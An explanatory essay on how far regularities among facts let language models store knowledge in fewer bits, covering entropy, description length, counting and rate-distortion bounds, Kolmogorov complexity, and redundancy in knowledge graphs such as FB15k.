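# Arbitrary and structured facts: how far regularities in the world compress what language models store

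## What arbitrary and structured facts are, and what compressing them means

A large language model is a neural network that learns many facts about the world as it learns to predict text. It stores these facts only in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and current models have billions of them. Some facts need less space than others because they are much easier to predict from what else the model has stored.

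The phone number of a woman born in Lyon is mostly random, and very little else about her would help anyone guess it. Her native language is probably French, though it might be Arabic or Portuguese. Her continent of birth adds no information for anyone who knows that Lyon is in Europe.

Researchers often write facts like these as *fact triples* of entity, attribute and value, for example (France, capital, Paris). An *arbitrary fact* is one whose value other facts do not help to predict, beyond how common each value is overall. A *structured fact* is one whose value other facts help to predict, fully or partly. It is a *derivable fact* if other stored facts fully determine its value. For example, Lyon is in Europe because Lyon is in France and France is in Europe. The questions are how much such regularities could shorten the description of a large body of facts, and how much of that saving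 trained models achieve.

### Counting the bits

Identifying one of N equally likely values takes log₂ N bits, so choosing between two takes one bit. A phone number made of ten random digits has 10¹⁰ possible values and takes 33.2 bits. A date of birth in the past 80 years is one of about 29,220 days and takes about 14.8 bits. When some values are more common than others, a good code gives the common ones shorter labels, which lowers the average number of bits. That average is the *entropy*, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), where p(x) is the probability of the value x.

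*Conditional entropy*, H(Y|X), is the average number of bits needed to specify Y to a reader who already knows X. Someone who knows the year of birth needs only 8.5 more bits for the day. Country and native language are a more typical pair, because the link between them is imperfect. For example, eight countries might have equal populations and a different majority language each. In each country, 90% of people grow up speaking the majority language, and the other 10% are split evenly among the other seven languages. Specifying a person's native language then takes 3 bits if the country is unknown, because all eight languages are equally common, and 0.75 bits on average if the country is known.

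A *description length* is the number of bits in a description from which a reader can rebuild the data exactly. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, illustrates the idea with three sequences of 10,000 binary digits. The first repeats 0001, so a one-line program that prints the pattern 2,500 times describes it completely. The second comes from tosses of a fair coin, and its shortest program is almost certainly about as long as the sequence, because the program can only list the digits. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s. No rule gives its next digit, but the imbalance alone shortens the description to roughly 7,200 bits.

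Many collections of facts are, like that last sequence, only partly regular. The standard way to describe such data is a *two-part code*, which gives the rules first and then whatever they leave open, including exceptions. In Grünwald's notation, the best hypothesis H for the data D minimises L(H) + L(D|H), where L(H) is the length of the rules and L(D|H) = −log₂ P(D|H) is the length of the data once the rules are known. Adding a rule shortens the total only if it saves more bits than it takes to state.

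The eight imaginary countries lie on four continents, two on each. The rule for languages is a table of eight entries at 3 bits each, or 24 bits in total. For 1,000 people, recording who follows the rule and what the others speak takes about 750 more bits. The rule for continents is a table of eight entries at 2 bits each, or 16 bits in total, and it has no exceptions.

| Attribute, for 1,000 people | Bits if stored separately | Bits if the relations are used |
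|---|---|---|
| Country of birth | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Native language | 3,000 | about 774 |
| Continent of birth | 2,000 | 16 |
| Phone number (ten random digits) | 33,219 | 33,219 |
| Total | 41,219 | about 37,009 |

The total for separate storage is the *independent count*, the number of bits needed if the code ignores all relations between facts. The *joint minimum* is the fewest bits that can store all the facts when the code uses every relation between them. The right-hand total is very close to this minimum. Country, language and continent on their own shrink by more than half, from 8,000 bits to about 3,790. With the phone numbers included, the saving falls to about 10%. How well a set of facts compresses therefore depends heavily on what share of its bits comes from facts like phone numbers.

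Nobody can compute the joint minimum exactly for real facts. The Kolmogorov complexity of a body of data is the length of the shortest program that prints it, and Grünwald notes that no program can find that shortest program in every case. The digits of π, for example, look random, but a short program can print any number of them. So unless an experimenter drew the values at random, calling facts arbitrary means that nobody has found a regularity in them.

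The length also depends on what the reader of the description already has. Cull and McCarthy (2026), in *Specification Oracles*, give the example of a circle. A PNG image has to record it pixel by pixel, but an SVG file can just specify it as a circle, because circles are built into the SVG format. Neural networks add another difficulty, because a two-part code for a network has to round the parameters to some precision. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) points out that the choice of precision shifts the balance between the two parts.

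### Most facts are a mixture

Arbitrary and structured are the ends of a scale, and a single fact can have a part at each end. In a ten-digit North American phone number the first three digits are an area code. Someone who knows the city can often fill those in, which saves up to 10 bits, but the other seven digits still take 23.3. (The saving runs the other way too, since an area code gives away the place. A description can only collect it once.)

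Founding years are similar. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tries to test models on facts they cannot infer, but acknowledges that hardly any fact is perfectly incompressible. General knowledge narrows an institution's founding year to about 500 candidates, and picking the right one still takes about 9 bits.

After trying to trace how one model recalls which sport an athlete plays, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind called the middle of the scale "memorisation with rules of thumb". English plurals are its example: adding "s" works most of the time, but "children" has to be memorised. The team also gives the example of a scatter of points, each with a colour and a shape. Neither property can be predicted from a point's position, but blue points are nearly always circles and red points nearly always crosses, so memorising the two properties together should take less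 capacity than memorising them separately. At the far end is pure memorisation, where past examples don't help with a new one beyond showing the base rates. For example, knowing that LeBron James plays for the Lakers is little help in naming Donovan Mitchell's team.

Work on hallucination (the production of plausible falsehoods by language models) uses "arbitrary" in nearly the same way. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) applies it to facts whose truth cannot be determined from the training data, and contrasts them with systematic facts such as arithmetic. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) applies it where no succinct pattern explains the answers. The standard example is a person's birthday, for which one date is right and 364 are wrong. For storage, a fact is arbitrary if it cannot be inferred from anything else, so a birthday stays arbitrary however often the training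 text repeats it.

### Lookup table or regular world

People disagree about how far regularities shorten a description of what a language model knows. The question matters most in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks into parts that humans can understand, because a complete description of a model must include whatever the model cannot derive. If a model has memorised a million unrelated birthdates, a complete description must include about 14.8 million bits (a little under two megabytes) for the birthdates, however short the rest of the description is.

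One view is that a model's factual knowledge is a *lookup table*, a store with a separate entry for each item and no rule connecting the entries. On this view, no explanation of the knowledge can be shorter than the table. Google DeepMind's team argues this for facts that are purely memorised. An interpreter explains a computation by looking for intermediate steps that represent some general property of the input relevant to the answer. If a fact-lookup task had such a property, the property would also help with unseen cases, and the task would not be pure memorisation. The intermediate steps can therefore only be mixtures of features specific to single examples, and the only faithful explanation is to write out the table. This argument seems right, but it is close to true by definition, and the team thinks that many real fact-lookup tasks can be partly solved with rules of thumb.

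Li argues more broadly that better training methods fit more reasoning and language skill into fewer parameters, but don't compress facts in the same way. For example, nobody can work out that USTC Hackergame, a Chinese hacking contest, began in 2014, so a model has to store the year. This example is hard to dispute, but Li chose questions of this kind and filtered out any whose answer follows from a rule, so they can't show what share of a model's knowledge must be stored this way.

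*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that an explanation of less than a kilobyte is unlikely to capture what the terabytes of weights in an advanced model do. If it could, the model itself could perhaps be orders of magnitude smaller. But perhaps the model could be smaller, since the argument doesn't show that all the terabytes are necessary. A terabyte is also a billion times larger than a kilobyte, so a useful explanation might be much longer than a kilobyte and still far shorter than the weights. The commentary is more convincing when it warns that a compressed explanation loses the edge cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer. These are the exceptions in a two-part code, and omitting them shortens the description only by making it incomplete.

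The opposing view is that the world is regular enough to shorten the table a great deal. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a form of understanding in which a model stops relying on memorised facts and finds a compact "circuit" that connects them. This is easy to believe for arithmetic, where one procedure generates every answer, but much less obvious for people's birthplaces or the founding dates of museums, where any rule would leave most of the bits undetermined.

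Evidence that a model stores facts in an orderly way does not show that it has compressed them. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, trained models to memorise which nodes of a graph are neighbours. The models learned something like a map, in which the vectors for two nodes reflect how far apart the nodes are, even if the pair never appeared together in training. This map need not be shorter than a list of neighbouring pairs, which the models could have stored instead. According to the researchers, the list grows with the number of edges in the graph, while the map grows with the number of nodes times the number of dimensions in each vector. A tree has one fewer edge than it has nodes, so the list is shorter for a tree.

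*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai et al., 2026) reports a similar result for random facts about many subjects, with relations such as a person's birthplace or native language. In its construction, each subject's vector encodes all of that subject's answers, and a small network only has to pick out the one needed. The network can be tiny because it holds no facts. But each subject needs its own vector, and the total number of parameters is about the same as for a lookup. An orderly geometric structure inside a model therefore doesn't prove that the model has saved space.

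### The two gaps behind the word "loose"

Someone might calculate a minimum size for a model by adding up its facts one by one. The objection that this bound is loose could refer to either of two gaps.

The gap between the independent count and the joint minimum is a property of the collection of facts, not of any model trained on them. The joint entropy of two facts X and Y, H(X) + H(Y|X), is never more than their independent count, H(X) + H(Y), and equals it only when X and Y are independent. So when facts depend on each other, the independent count is not a lower bound on storage, and a better code can use fewer bits. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) gives a simple model of the saving, in which one base fact determines a whole block of derived facts through known rules. With 1,000 facts in blocks of five and 16 equally likely values for each fact, the independent count is 4,000 bits and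 the joint minimum is 800 (taking the rules as given). The 200 base facts must still be stored, but the other 800 can be derived from them.

How far a model's storage exceeds the joint minimum depends on the model. The model may fail to learn a regularity, or learn it and still store the facts one by one. It may also use many more parameters for a fact than the fact needs. Facts also share the parameters with other knowledge. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) treats general patterns, such as grammar and logic, as competing with random facts for a limited information capacity, and argues that models use this capacity for the patterns first because they reduce the training error most.

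We can infer little about one kind of gap from a large gap of the other kind. The two differed in an experiment by Cull and McCarthy, who generated imaginary worlds with 596 facts each, about rooms, doors, factions and items. They set the attributes of rooms and doors at random in some worlds and by rules in others. Under the rules, for instance, all the rooms in a region had the same hazard and building material. A language model, Qwen2.5-7B, then stored the facts of a world either in a small set of extra trainable weights or in a text note of at most 16 KiB that it wrote for itself. Cull and McCarthy varied the storage allowed and averaged accuracy over the range.

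With the extra weights, accuracy was 18.5 percentage points higher on the rule-based worlds than on the random ones (95% interval 15.2 to 21.8, though from only three random seeds). The advantage was smaller where several rules interlocked than where a region repeated its own values. With notes, the difference was 1.1 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This may be because the notes repeated shared facts. In one world with a shared hazard, "ash bloom", the model had written the hazard out again for room after room. Both systems were given the same redundancy, but only the trained weights exploited it. Cull and McCarthy acknowledge that their experiment cannot establish whether this is because weights are a better medium or because gradient training is a better way to learn than rewriting a note.

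The trained weights were also far from the joint minimum. The smallest set took up about 175 KiB, or roughly 2,400 bits per fact, even for facts as simple as the lighting in a room. Cull and McCarthy warn against treating their storage figures as lower bounds on the complexity of the worlds. Higher accuracy at a given size is good evidence that the weights used some of the regularity, but it does not show how many bits they saved.

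## How few bits a set of facts can be stored in, in theory

N independent facts, each with K equally likely values, can turn out in Kᴺ different ways. A memory of B bits has 2ᴮ possible states. If two different sets of facts are stored as the same state, the answers read from that state are the same for both sets, so some must be wrong for at least one of them. Perfect recall therefore needs a separate state for every possible set, so 2ᴮ ≥ Kᴺ. Taking logarithms gives the counting bound, B ≥ N log₂ K. For the birthdays of 1,000 people, with 365 possible dates, the bound is 8,512 bits.

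The bound applies to any kind of memory, including the weights of a neural network and a file on a disk. A memory even 20 bits too small has only one state for about every million possible sets of facts, so it can get everything right for at most one set in a million.

### Names, values and a dictionary

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) extends the bound to cover a model that may recall the facts imperfectly and that has to learn which names exist and what values are possible, as well as the facts themselves.

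Their proof uses an artificial world. Someone draws N names at random from N₀ candidates and gives each person A attributes (the paper's own letter is K). For every attribute there is a dictionary of D strings, drawn at random from all the strings of L tokens that a vocabulary of T tokens allows. Each value consists of C random entries from the dictionary, one after another. A model that reproduces all of this without error needs, apart from smaller terms, at least

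N log₂((N₀ − N)/N) + N·A·C·log₂ D + A·D·log₂((Tᴸ − D)/D) bits.

The names term is the number of bits needed to specify which N of the N₀ candidates exist. The values term is the counting bound for N·A·C entries, each of which is one of D strings. The dictionary term is the number of bits needed to choose those D strings from the Tᴸ possible ones. A code that writes out these three parts is about as long as the bound, so the bound can't be improved much.

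Storing a regularity can save more bits than it uses, as a dictionary does in this small example. Suppose each of a million people has a five-letter code, and only 1,000 different codes are in use. Writing out each person's code takes 23.5 bits per person. Storing the 1,000 codes once takes about 15,000 bits, and identifying each person's code in that list then takes only 10 bits. The total falls from 23.5 million bits to about 10 million.

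The full theorem also covers models that make mistakes. It uses the cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. A model that gives every correct value a probability of one half counts as storing one bit less per value than a perfect model. Allen-Zhu and Li use the theorem to convert a trained model's losses into a number of stored bits, which gives about 2 bits per parameter for well-trained models. The theorem assumes that names, dictionaries and values are uniformly random, and that there are many more people than dictionary entries (N must be at least on the order of D log N).

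Most of their experiments use synthetic biographies, which are closer to real text and each contain six attributes and a pronoun. The values contain the following amounts of information.

| Attribute | Possible values | Bits per person |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 (200 years, 12 months, 28 days) | 16.0 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.6 |
| University | 300 | 8.2 |
| Major | 100 | 6.6 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.0 |
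| Gender, shown by the pronoun | 2 | 1.0 |
| Working city | follows from the employer | 0 |
| Total, before rounding | | 47.6 |

The working city is derivable from the employer's name, because everyone works in the city where their employer has its headquarters. A model has to learn the locations of the 263 headquarters only once. Even if every employer were in a different city, that table would take only about 2,100 bits, not counting the cities' names, whereas storing the city separately for each of ten million people could take up to 80 million bits. All the other attributes are independent by design, so the working city accounts for the whole difference between the independent count and the joint minimum of these biographies. Real biographies would have more overlap, since someone's major helps predict their employer.

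The 47.6 bits don't include the person's name. There are 160 million candidate names, and under the formula each name takes about 10.6 bits to store if there are 100,000 people but only 4 bits if there are ten million, because a larger share of the candidate names is then in use. The figure also excludes the dictionary of possible values, such as the list of 300 universities, as if the model already had it.

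The bound holds only if the facts are drawn at random after the model's design is final. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that no such bound is possible for one fixed dataset, because a model could have that dataset built into its architecture and recall it perfectly without any trainable parameters. With two datasets built in, the model would need only one bit of memory to choose between them. The bound therefore applies to the average over the many sets of facts that might have been drawn.

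This loophole probably matters little in practice, because the code that defines a language model's architecture is short and doesn't contain facts such as people's birthdays. The more serious difficulty is that real facts don't come from a known distribution, so nobody knows how many regularities they contain.

### The one actual world

The loophole disappears if the count includes everything needed to reproduce the facts, including the program. The minimum is then the Kolmogorov complexity of the facts, which is the length of the shortest program that prints them. According to *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, this measure is attractive because it applies to a single object and needs no assumptions about probabilities, whereas Shannon's entropy is an average over a probability distribution. Since there is only one actual world, a measure that applies to a single object suits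 the facts about it.

The choice of programming language changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits, however long the data. This constant hardly matters for a large body of facts, unless the language already has many facts built in. Vereshchagin and Vitányi's *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection* gives a counterpart to the rule for joint entropy. Up to a constant, the complexity of two pieces of data together is the complexity of the first plus the number of bits still needed for the second once a shortest program for the first is available. A joint minimum can therefore be defined without probabilities.

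Vereshchagin and Vitányi also separate the meaningful information in data from the accidental information. In their example, a series of observations of heavenly bodies reduces to the laws of gravity, which are the meaningful part, and a set of observed parameters. For facts about people, the meaningful part might include the link between country and language, and the accidental part would include who was born where.

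Any description of the data gives an upper bound on its Kolmogorov complexity, and a shorter description gives a tighter one. A compressed file counts as a description if the total includes the length of the decompression program. In principle, a computer could also run every short program in parallel and keep the shortest one that has printed the data so far. The bound would fall over time and eventually reach the minimum, but nobody would know when it had done so, because a shorter program might still be running and there is no general way to tell whether it will ever finish.

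The lower bounds that can be proved are much weaker. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed that every formal system has a limit, in bits, above which it cannot prove that any particular string needs more bits to describe, even though nearly all strings do. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) notes that this limit is often no more than a few thousand bits. So nobody can prove that the facts in an encyclopaedia need more than a few thousand bits, let alone the billions that counting them would suggest.

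We shouldn't expect a set of facts to have a tiny description. There are 2ⁿ strings of n binary digits but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter programs, and *On the impossibility of discovering a formula for primes using AI* (2023) uses this to prove that some strings have no shorter description. By the same count, fewer than one string in a million can shrink by more than 20 bits. If phone numbers were assigned roughly at random, a list of them is almost certainly incompressible, though we have no proof of this for any particular list.

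### Short descriptions that a learner misses

Data can have a short description that is of no use to a learner. For example, a short program can generate the digits of π. In *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026), a trained model predicted each binary digit of π from the ones before it. Its loss stayed at one bit per digit throughout, the same as for coin tosses.

The model could compress other mathematical sequences. Each term of the Rudin–Shapiro sequence is a simple function of the binary digits of its position, but correlations between pairs of terms don't reveal the pattern. The model's code length for this sequence fell to 0.04 bits per symbol after a million digits. It fell to 0.13 for the Kolakoski sequence, which describes its own run lengths. For a sequence that marks which numbers are prime, it settled at 0.28, compared with 0.37 for a predictor that uses only the rate at which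 primes become rarer.

The explanation in *Learning to Learn a Language*, that nothing in the opening digits of π reveals the rule, is slightly too strong, because a search through all short programs would eventually find it. But no practical learner searches that way, and a fact that follows from a rule nobody can find takes as many bits to store as an arbitrary one.

Finzi and colleagues try to build this kind of limitation into the definition of information. They start from a two-part code but allow only programs that run within a time limit T. Among these they choose the program P that minimises

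|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and the other term is the average number of bits needed to specify the data X with the program's help. They call the length of the best program the *epiplexity* of the data, meaning the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract. The other term is the *time-bounded entropy*, which is whatever still looks random to that observer. A longer time limit can only reduce the sum of the two.

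Finzi and colleagues' clearest result concerns pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random seed into a long string that no fast program can tell from coin tosses. If a 256-bit seed produces a million bits, the entropy of the output is only 256 bits, since the seed determines everything. But they prove that for any observer limited to polynomial time, the time-bounded entropy is almost the full length of the output and the epiplexity is close to a constant. Such an observer sees roughly a million bits of noise with almost no structure to learn. The proof assumes that secure pseudorandom generators exist, which cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

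This could happen with facts too. Finzi and colleagues describe a common way to generate random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on with a secret key. If a government issued identity numbers this way, anyone with the key could derive every number from its place in the series. To a model without the key, the numbers would be as arbitrary as lottery results. The joint minimum would be tiny, but failing to reach it would not be a fault in the model.

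π is a different case, strictly speaking. The time limit in the definition applies to running the program, and programs for π run quickly, so by this definition its digits are not random at all. The model's problem was finding the program. Finzi and colleagues mention in a footnote that one could instead restrict the choice to programs that a given training method can reach, which would be the right restriction for π and perhaps for many regularities among facts. That version would be closer to what a language model can hope for, but also much harder to calculate.

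### Allowing mistakes

A memory can be smaller if some of its answers may be wrong. *The Cost of Compression* applies a standard result from information theory, the *rate-distortion function*, to facts with K equally likely values. If a share ε of the answers may be wrong, each fact needs at least

R(ε) = log₂ K − h(ε) − ε log₂(K − 1) bits,

where h(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability ε.

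The formula makes sense if one imagines correcting the faulty answers afterwards. It takes h(ε) bits per fact to mark which answers are wrong, and ε log₂(K − 1) bits per fact to pick the right value from the K − 1 others. The faulty memory and the corrections together amount to a perfect memory, so the faulty memory can't save more than the corrections cost. (The same sum gave the 0.75 bits for native languages in the eight imaginary countries, where the majority language is the wrong answer for 10% of people.)

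With K = 10, perfect recall requires 3.32 bits per fact. An error rate of 1% lowers this to 3.21 bits, and an error rate of 10% lowers it to about 2.54. At 90%, no storage is needed, because guessing has the same error rate. Storing eight ninths of the facts perfectly and guessing the rest also produces 10% errors, but it is less efficient, requiring 2.95 bits per fact. Allowing errors saves proportionally less storage when a fact has many possible values. For birthdays, a 10% error rate reduces storage by about 16%, from 8.51 to 7.19 bits, compared with 24% for K = 10.

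*The Cost of Compression* then adds questions whose answers the learner never saw. Out of N possible questions, suppose M appear in training and the memory has B bits. The overall error rate is at least

(M/N)·δ(B/M) + (1 − M/N)(1 − 1/K),

where δ(r) is the lowest error rate possible with r bits per fact, so it is the rate-distortion function read backwards. The proof takes three steps. A memory of B bits can carry at most B bits of information about the M answers. Answers computed from the memory can't contain more information than the memory does, so the error rate on those questions is at least δ(B/M). On the other questions the learner can only guess, and is wrong with probability 1 − 1/K.

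A memory of 160 bits can hold about 48 facts without error if each fact has ten possible values. With large numbers of facts, codes can get arbitrarily close to the theoretical limit, so 160 million bits can hold either 48 million such facts perfectly or about 63 million with one answer in ten wrong. The second option gives about 57 million correct answers, so an ideal memory should allow some errors if the only goal is to maximize the number of correct answers.

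The bound assumes that answers are uniformly random, that test questions are equally likely, and that the learner can't look anything up. It also assumes that the learner knows which questions it has seen without having to store that information. If the memory has to record this too, it needs about log₂ C(N, M) more bits, where C(N, M) is the number of ways to choose M questions out of N. For example, if 100,000 out of a million possible questions have stored answers, recording which ones takes about 469,000 bits, or 4.7 bits per stored fact. For ten-valued facts, that is more than the answer itself takes. The names term in Allen-Zhu and Li's bound accounts for the same kind of extra storage.

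An approximate list takes fewer bits than an exact one. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* studies a model that estimates how likely a plausible statement is to be one of the known facts. When known facts are random and very rare among plausible statements, the memory needed per fact is the KL divergence between the distribution of confidence scores for facts and the distribution for non-facts, which measures how different the two are. Under logarithmic loss, the best use of limited memory is to give the same high confidence to every fact and to a share q of the non-facts. This takes log₂(1/q) bits per fact, which is 6.6 bits when q is 1% and 19.9 bits when q is one in a million. A model needs this memory to distinguish facts from non-facts, in addition to the memory it needs for answers.

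Structure changes the bound in *The Cost of Compression*, because each base fact then settles a block of c answers by known rules. If the learner has seen M base facts, the error rate is at least

(cM/N)·δ(B/M) + (1 − cM/N)(1 − 1/K).

Suppose a learner faces a million questions, each with ten possible answers, and has 332,000 bits of memory, enough to store about 100,000 answers without error. If all the answers are independent, the learner answers 100,000 questions correctly and guesses the other 900,000, so 81% of its answers are wrong. If the answers instead come in blocks of five, and each block takes only as much memory as a single answer, the same memory covers 500,000 questions and the error rate falls to 45%.

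This is a generous model of structure because it assumes that the rules take up no memory, have no exceptions and take no computation to apply. A real language model would need to store the rules and derive answers from them when asked. To name the continent of a person's birthplace, for example, it would have to combine the birthplace with a separately stored fact about that place. A model that can't do this has to store the continent for each person as well. With derived answers, one wrong base fact also makes every answer that depends on it wrong.

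### Sharing a memory between structure and random facts

The rules have to fit into the same parameters as the facts. An appendix to *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* works out the resulting competition in terms of mutual information, I(X; Y), which is the number of bits that X reveals about Y. Let W be the trained weights, Θ the structured part of the world (grammar, logic and general regularities) and F the random facts. If Θ and F are independent, then

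I(W; Θ, F) = I(W; Θ) + I(W; F) + I(F; Θ | W).

The left side is all the information the weights contain about the world. The last term is never negative, so the information about random facts is at most this total minus the information about structure. If a model can hold ten billion bits and uses seven billion for structure, at most three billion are left for random facts.

A memory that records only whether two coin tosses matched illustrates the last term. It contains one bit about the pair and nothing about either toss alone, so the last term accounts for the whole bit. Storing facts jointly like this leaves less capacity for random facts than the subtraction suggests.

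The argument is valid, but it assumes independence, which excludes the facts that are partly predictable. If structure helps to predict a fact, some of the bits about structure are also bits about that fact, and the two amounts can add up to more than the total. In the world of eight countries, learning the 24-bit table of majority languages reduces the memory needed for each person's native language from 3 bits to 0.75. For a thousand people this frees about 2,250 bits, some of which could be used for phone numbers. So structure competes for memory with the facts it can't predict, but it may well save more memory than it uses when it helps to predict the others.

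### Frequent patterns before rare facts

How should a learner divide a limited memory between rules and individual facts? The *Kolmogorov structure function* gives the ideal answer for any body of data. It allows the model part of a two-part code at most m bits and asks for the smallest possible number of bits in the other part:

h(m) = the minimum of −log₂ P(data), over all models P whose complexity is at most m.

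The thousand people in the eight countries show how the function behaves. With no rules, their four attributes take 41,219 bits. If a table must be stored whole or not at all, and the program that reads the tables isn't counted, a model of 16 bits can hold the table of continents, which leaves 39,219 bits for everything else. With 24 bits it is better to store the table of languages instead, which leaves 38,969. With 40 bits the model can hold both tables, which leaves 36,969. After that no regularities remain, and the model can only list phone numbers, birthplaces and the languages of people who are exceptions to the rule. Each extra bit in the model then removes only one bit from the rest.

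Real data needn't give such a neat curve. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that every curve that meets some obvious constraints is the structure function of some data. Any claim about the order in which a language model should learn things therefore needs assumptions about its training text.

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) supply such assumptions in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*. They argue that an efficient learner picks up frequent regularities such as syntax first, then common knowledge, and rare facts last. In their *Syntax-Knowledge model*, a piece of knowledge first determines the type of each sentence, and a syntax model then produces the words. The syntax model has a fixed number of parameters, while knowledge keeps growing with the amount of text.

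The knowledge grows by the Pitman–Yor Chinese restaurant process. Customers enter one at a time and either join an occupied table or start a new one, and each table stands for a cluster of knowledge. The nth customer joins a table of N_k people with probability (N_k − α)/(n − 1 + β), where α lies between 0 and 1 and β is another constant. With α = 0.5 and β = 1, suppose 100 customers sit at ten tables. The next customer has a 39% chance of joining a table of 40, a 0.5% chance of joining a particular table of one, and a 6% chance of starting a new table. Large tables tend to attract more customers while new tables keep appearing, much as some facts appear constantly in text but most appear rarely.

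Pan and colleagues then consider an ideal Bayesian learner that has read N sentences. Its excess loss per sentence, over and above the unavoidable randomness of the text, is at most of the order of

d_knw/N^(1−α) + n_s·d_syn/N,

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here d_knw is the number of parameters in one cluster of knowledge, and n_s·d_syn is the number in the syntax model. With α = 0.5, a hundred times more text reduces the syntax term by a factor of 100 and the knowledge term by a factor of only 10. This fits the claim that syntax comes first, but doesn't quite prove it, since both terms are upper bounds and the true losses could be lower. The result also assumes that sentences are independent draws and that small changes in the parameters change the text only slightly.

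Another theorem covers limited memory instead of limited text. It leaves out syntax and considers the best possible model with C bits, built by someone who knows the true distribution. If the frequency of the kth most common cluster is proportional to k^(−1/α), and the loss on each cluster falls exponentially as it receives more memory, the lowest achievable excess loss is proportional to C^(1−1/α). With α = 0.5, doubling the memory halves the excess loss. The best allocation gives memory to the frequent clusters and little or none to those beyond a certain rank, which rises in proportion to C. A model built this way would fail on rare facts, however often they appeared in its training text, unless it also had room for the more common ones.

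Pan and colleagues' experiments with synthetic profiles are consistent with this. When some people appeared much more often than others, small models learned only the most frequent people, and larger models also learned less frequent ones. Early in training, the loss fell for people of every frequency, which the researchers interpret as the model learning syntax. It then fell soonest for the most frequent people. When everyone appeared equally often, this order disappeared. As model size increased, the loss hardly changed until a critical size, then dropped sharply.

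How common a fact is differs from how structured it is. The theorem about limited memory assumes that, given the model, knowing one cluster of knowledge reveals nothing about any other, so it leaves out most of the regularities that could connect facts. It supports storing common knowledge before rare knowledge. A rule such as "people born in France usually speak French" ranks high because it helps with many sentences. But an arbitrary fact can be common too. A date that appears in thousands of documents, such as the day of the moon landing, may be worth storing before a perfectly regular pattern in the names of a few obscure beetles.

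## How predictable real collections of facts are

If you know that an animal is a bird, you also know that it has feathers and lays eggs, and that it can probably fly. Suppose a catalogue covers 1,000 species, 100 in each of 10 classes, and records 20 yes-or-no traits for every species. If each trait holds for about half of the species, storing it takes one bit per species, and storing all 20 traits separately takes 20,000 bits.

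A two-part code can begin with a table of the usual answer for each trait in each class, which has 200 entries and takes 200 bits. Each species then needs a class label, which takes log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. If 2% of the traits differ from the table, marking the exceptions takes h(0.02) = 0.141 bits per trait, or 2.83 bits per species. Marking an exception also corrects it, because a yes-or-no trait has only one other value. The total is about 6,350 bits, less than a third of the independent count, and the 400 exceptions account for almost half of it.

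More exceptions quickly eat up the saving:

| Share of traits that are exceptions | Total bits with classes | Saving on 20,000 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3,500 | 82% |
| 2% | 6,350 | 68% |
| 5% | 9,250 | 54% |
| 10% | 12,900 | 35% |
| 20% | 18,000 | 10% |
| 30% | 21,100 | none |

Above about 26% exceptions, the catalogue is shorter without the classes, even though the table still gives the right answer for most traits.

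A label also saves space overall only if several traits follow the class. With 2% exceptions, each such trait saves about 0.85 bits per species, so it takes at least four to save more bits than the label uses. With 10% exceptions, it takes at least seven. If the catalogue has to record each species' class anyway, the label adds no bits, and one dependent trait is enough.

The psychologists Collins and Quillian made this idea famous in 1969 as a theory of human memory. In their model, people store "breathes" with the concept "animal", and "Airedale" inherits it through "dog" and "mammal". Exceptions, such as penguins not flying, are stored lower in the hierarchy and override the general rule. This arrangement saves storage but slows recall, because a person has to climb the hierarchy to work out that Airedales breathe.

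People don't seem to make much use of hierarchies to reduce how many facts they store. In *Semantic Memory Redux*, Murphy, Hampton and Milovanovic taught volunteers new hierarchies, including nested categories of imaginary bugs, and timed their answers. Answers took longer for categories further apart, as the hierarchical model predicts, only in the last of four experiments, where the volunteers learned the hierarchy as pairs of category names. The researchers conclude that people can store facts in a hierarchy and infer the rest, but avoid doing so whenever possible.

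### The same fact twice

Most measurements of the regularities among real facts come from *knowledge graphs*, which are databases of fact triples. One of the largest was Freebase, with around 1.2 billion triples about more than 80 million entities, according to *Bringing Light Into the Dark* (2020). FB15k, a small extract with 14,951 entities, 1,345 relations and 592,213 triples, became a standard test for programs that predict missing facts. Researchers train the programs on 483,142 of the triples and test them on some of the others.

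FB15k is very redundant. Toutanova and Chen reported in *Observed versus latent features for knowledge base and text inference* (2015) that 80.9% of its test triples connect two entities that a training triple also connects. A simple program that used only these direct links, and learned which relations tend to occur together, put the right entity among its first ten guesses about 80% of the time, as often as the best neural method they tried. The program's much higher average score suggests that its first guess was right more often than the neural method's.

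*Bringing Light Into the Dark* calls all of these linked triples inverses, but the 80.9% includes other kinds of link, such as the one between living in a city and working there. Akrami, Saeef and colleagues (2020), in *Realistic Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods*, counted the true inverses using Freebase's own list of reverse relations. In the training set, 338,340 triples form 169,170 reverse pairs. One triple in each pair follows from the other, so 35% of the training triples can be derived from others in the set.

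The rules for deriving reverse triples take few bits to store. Specifying that two of the 1,345 relations are reverses of each other takes about 20 bits, so the full list would take less than 14,000 bits even if every relation had a partner. The training set contains 483,142 of the about 300 billion possible triples with these entities and relations, and specifying which ones takes roughly 10 million bits. Leaving out one triple from each reverse pair saves about a third of that.

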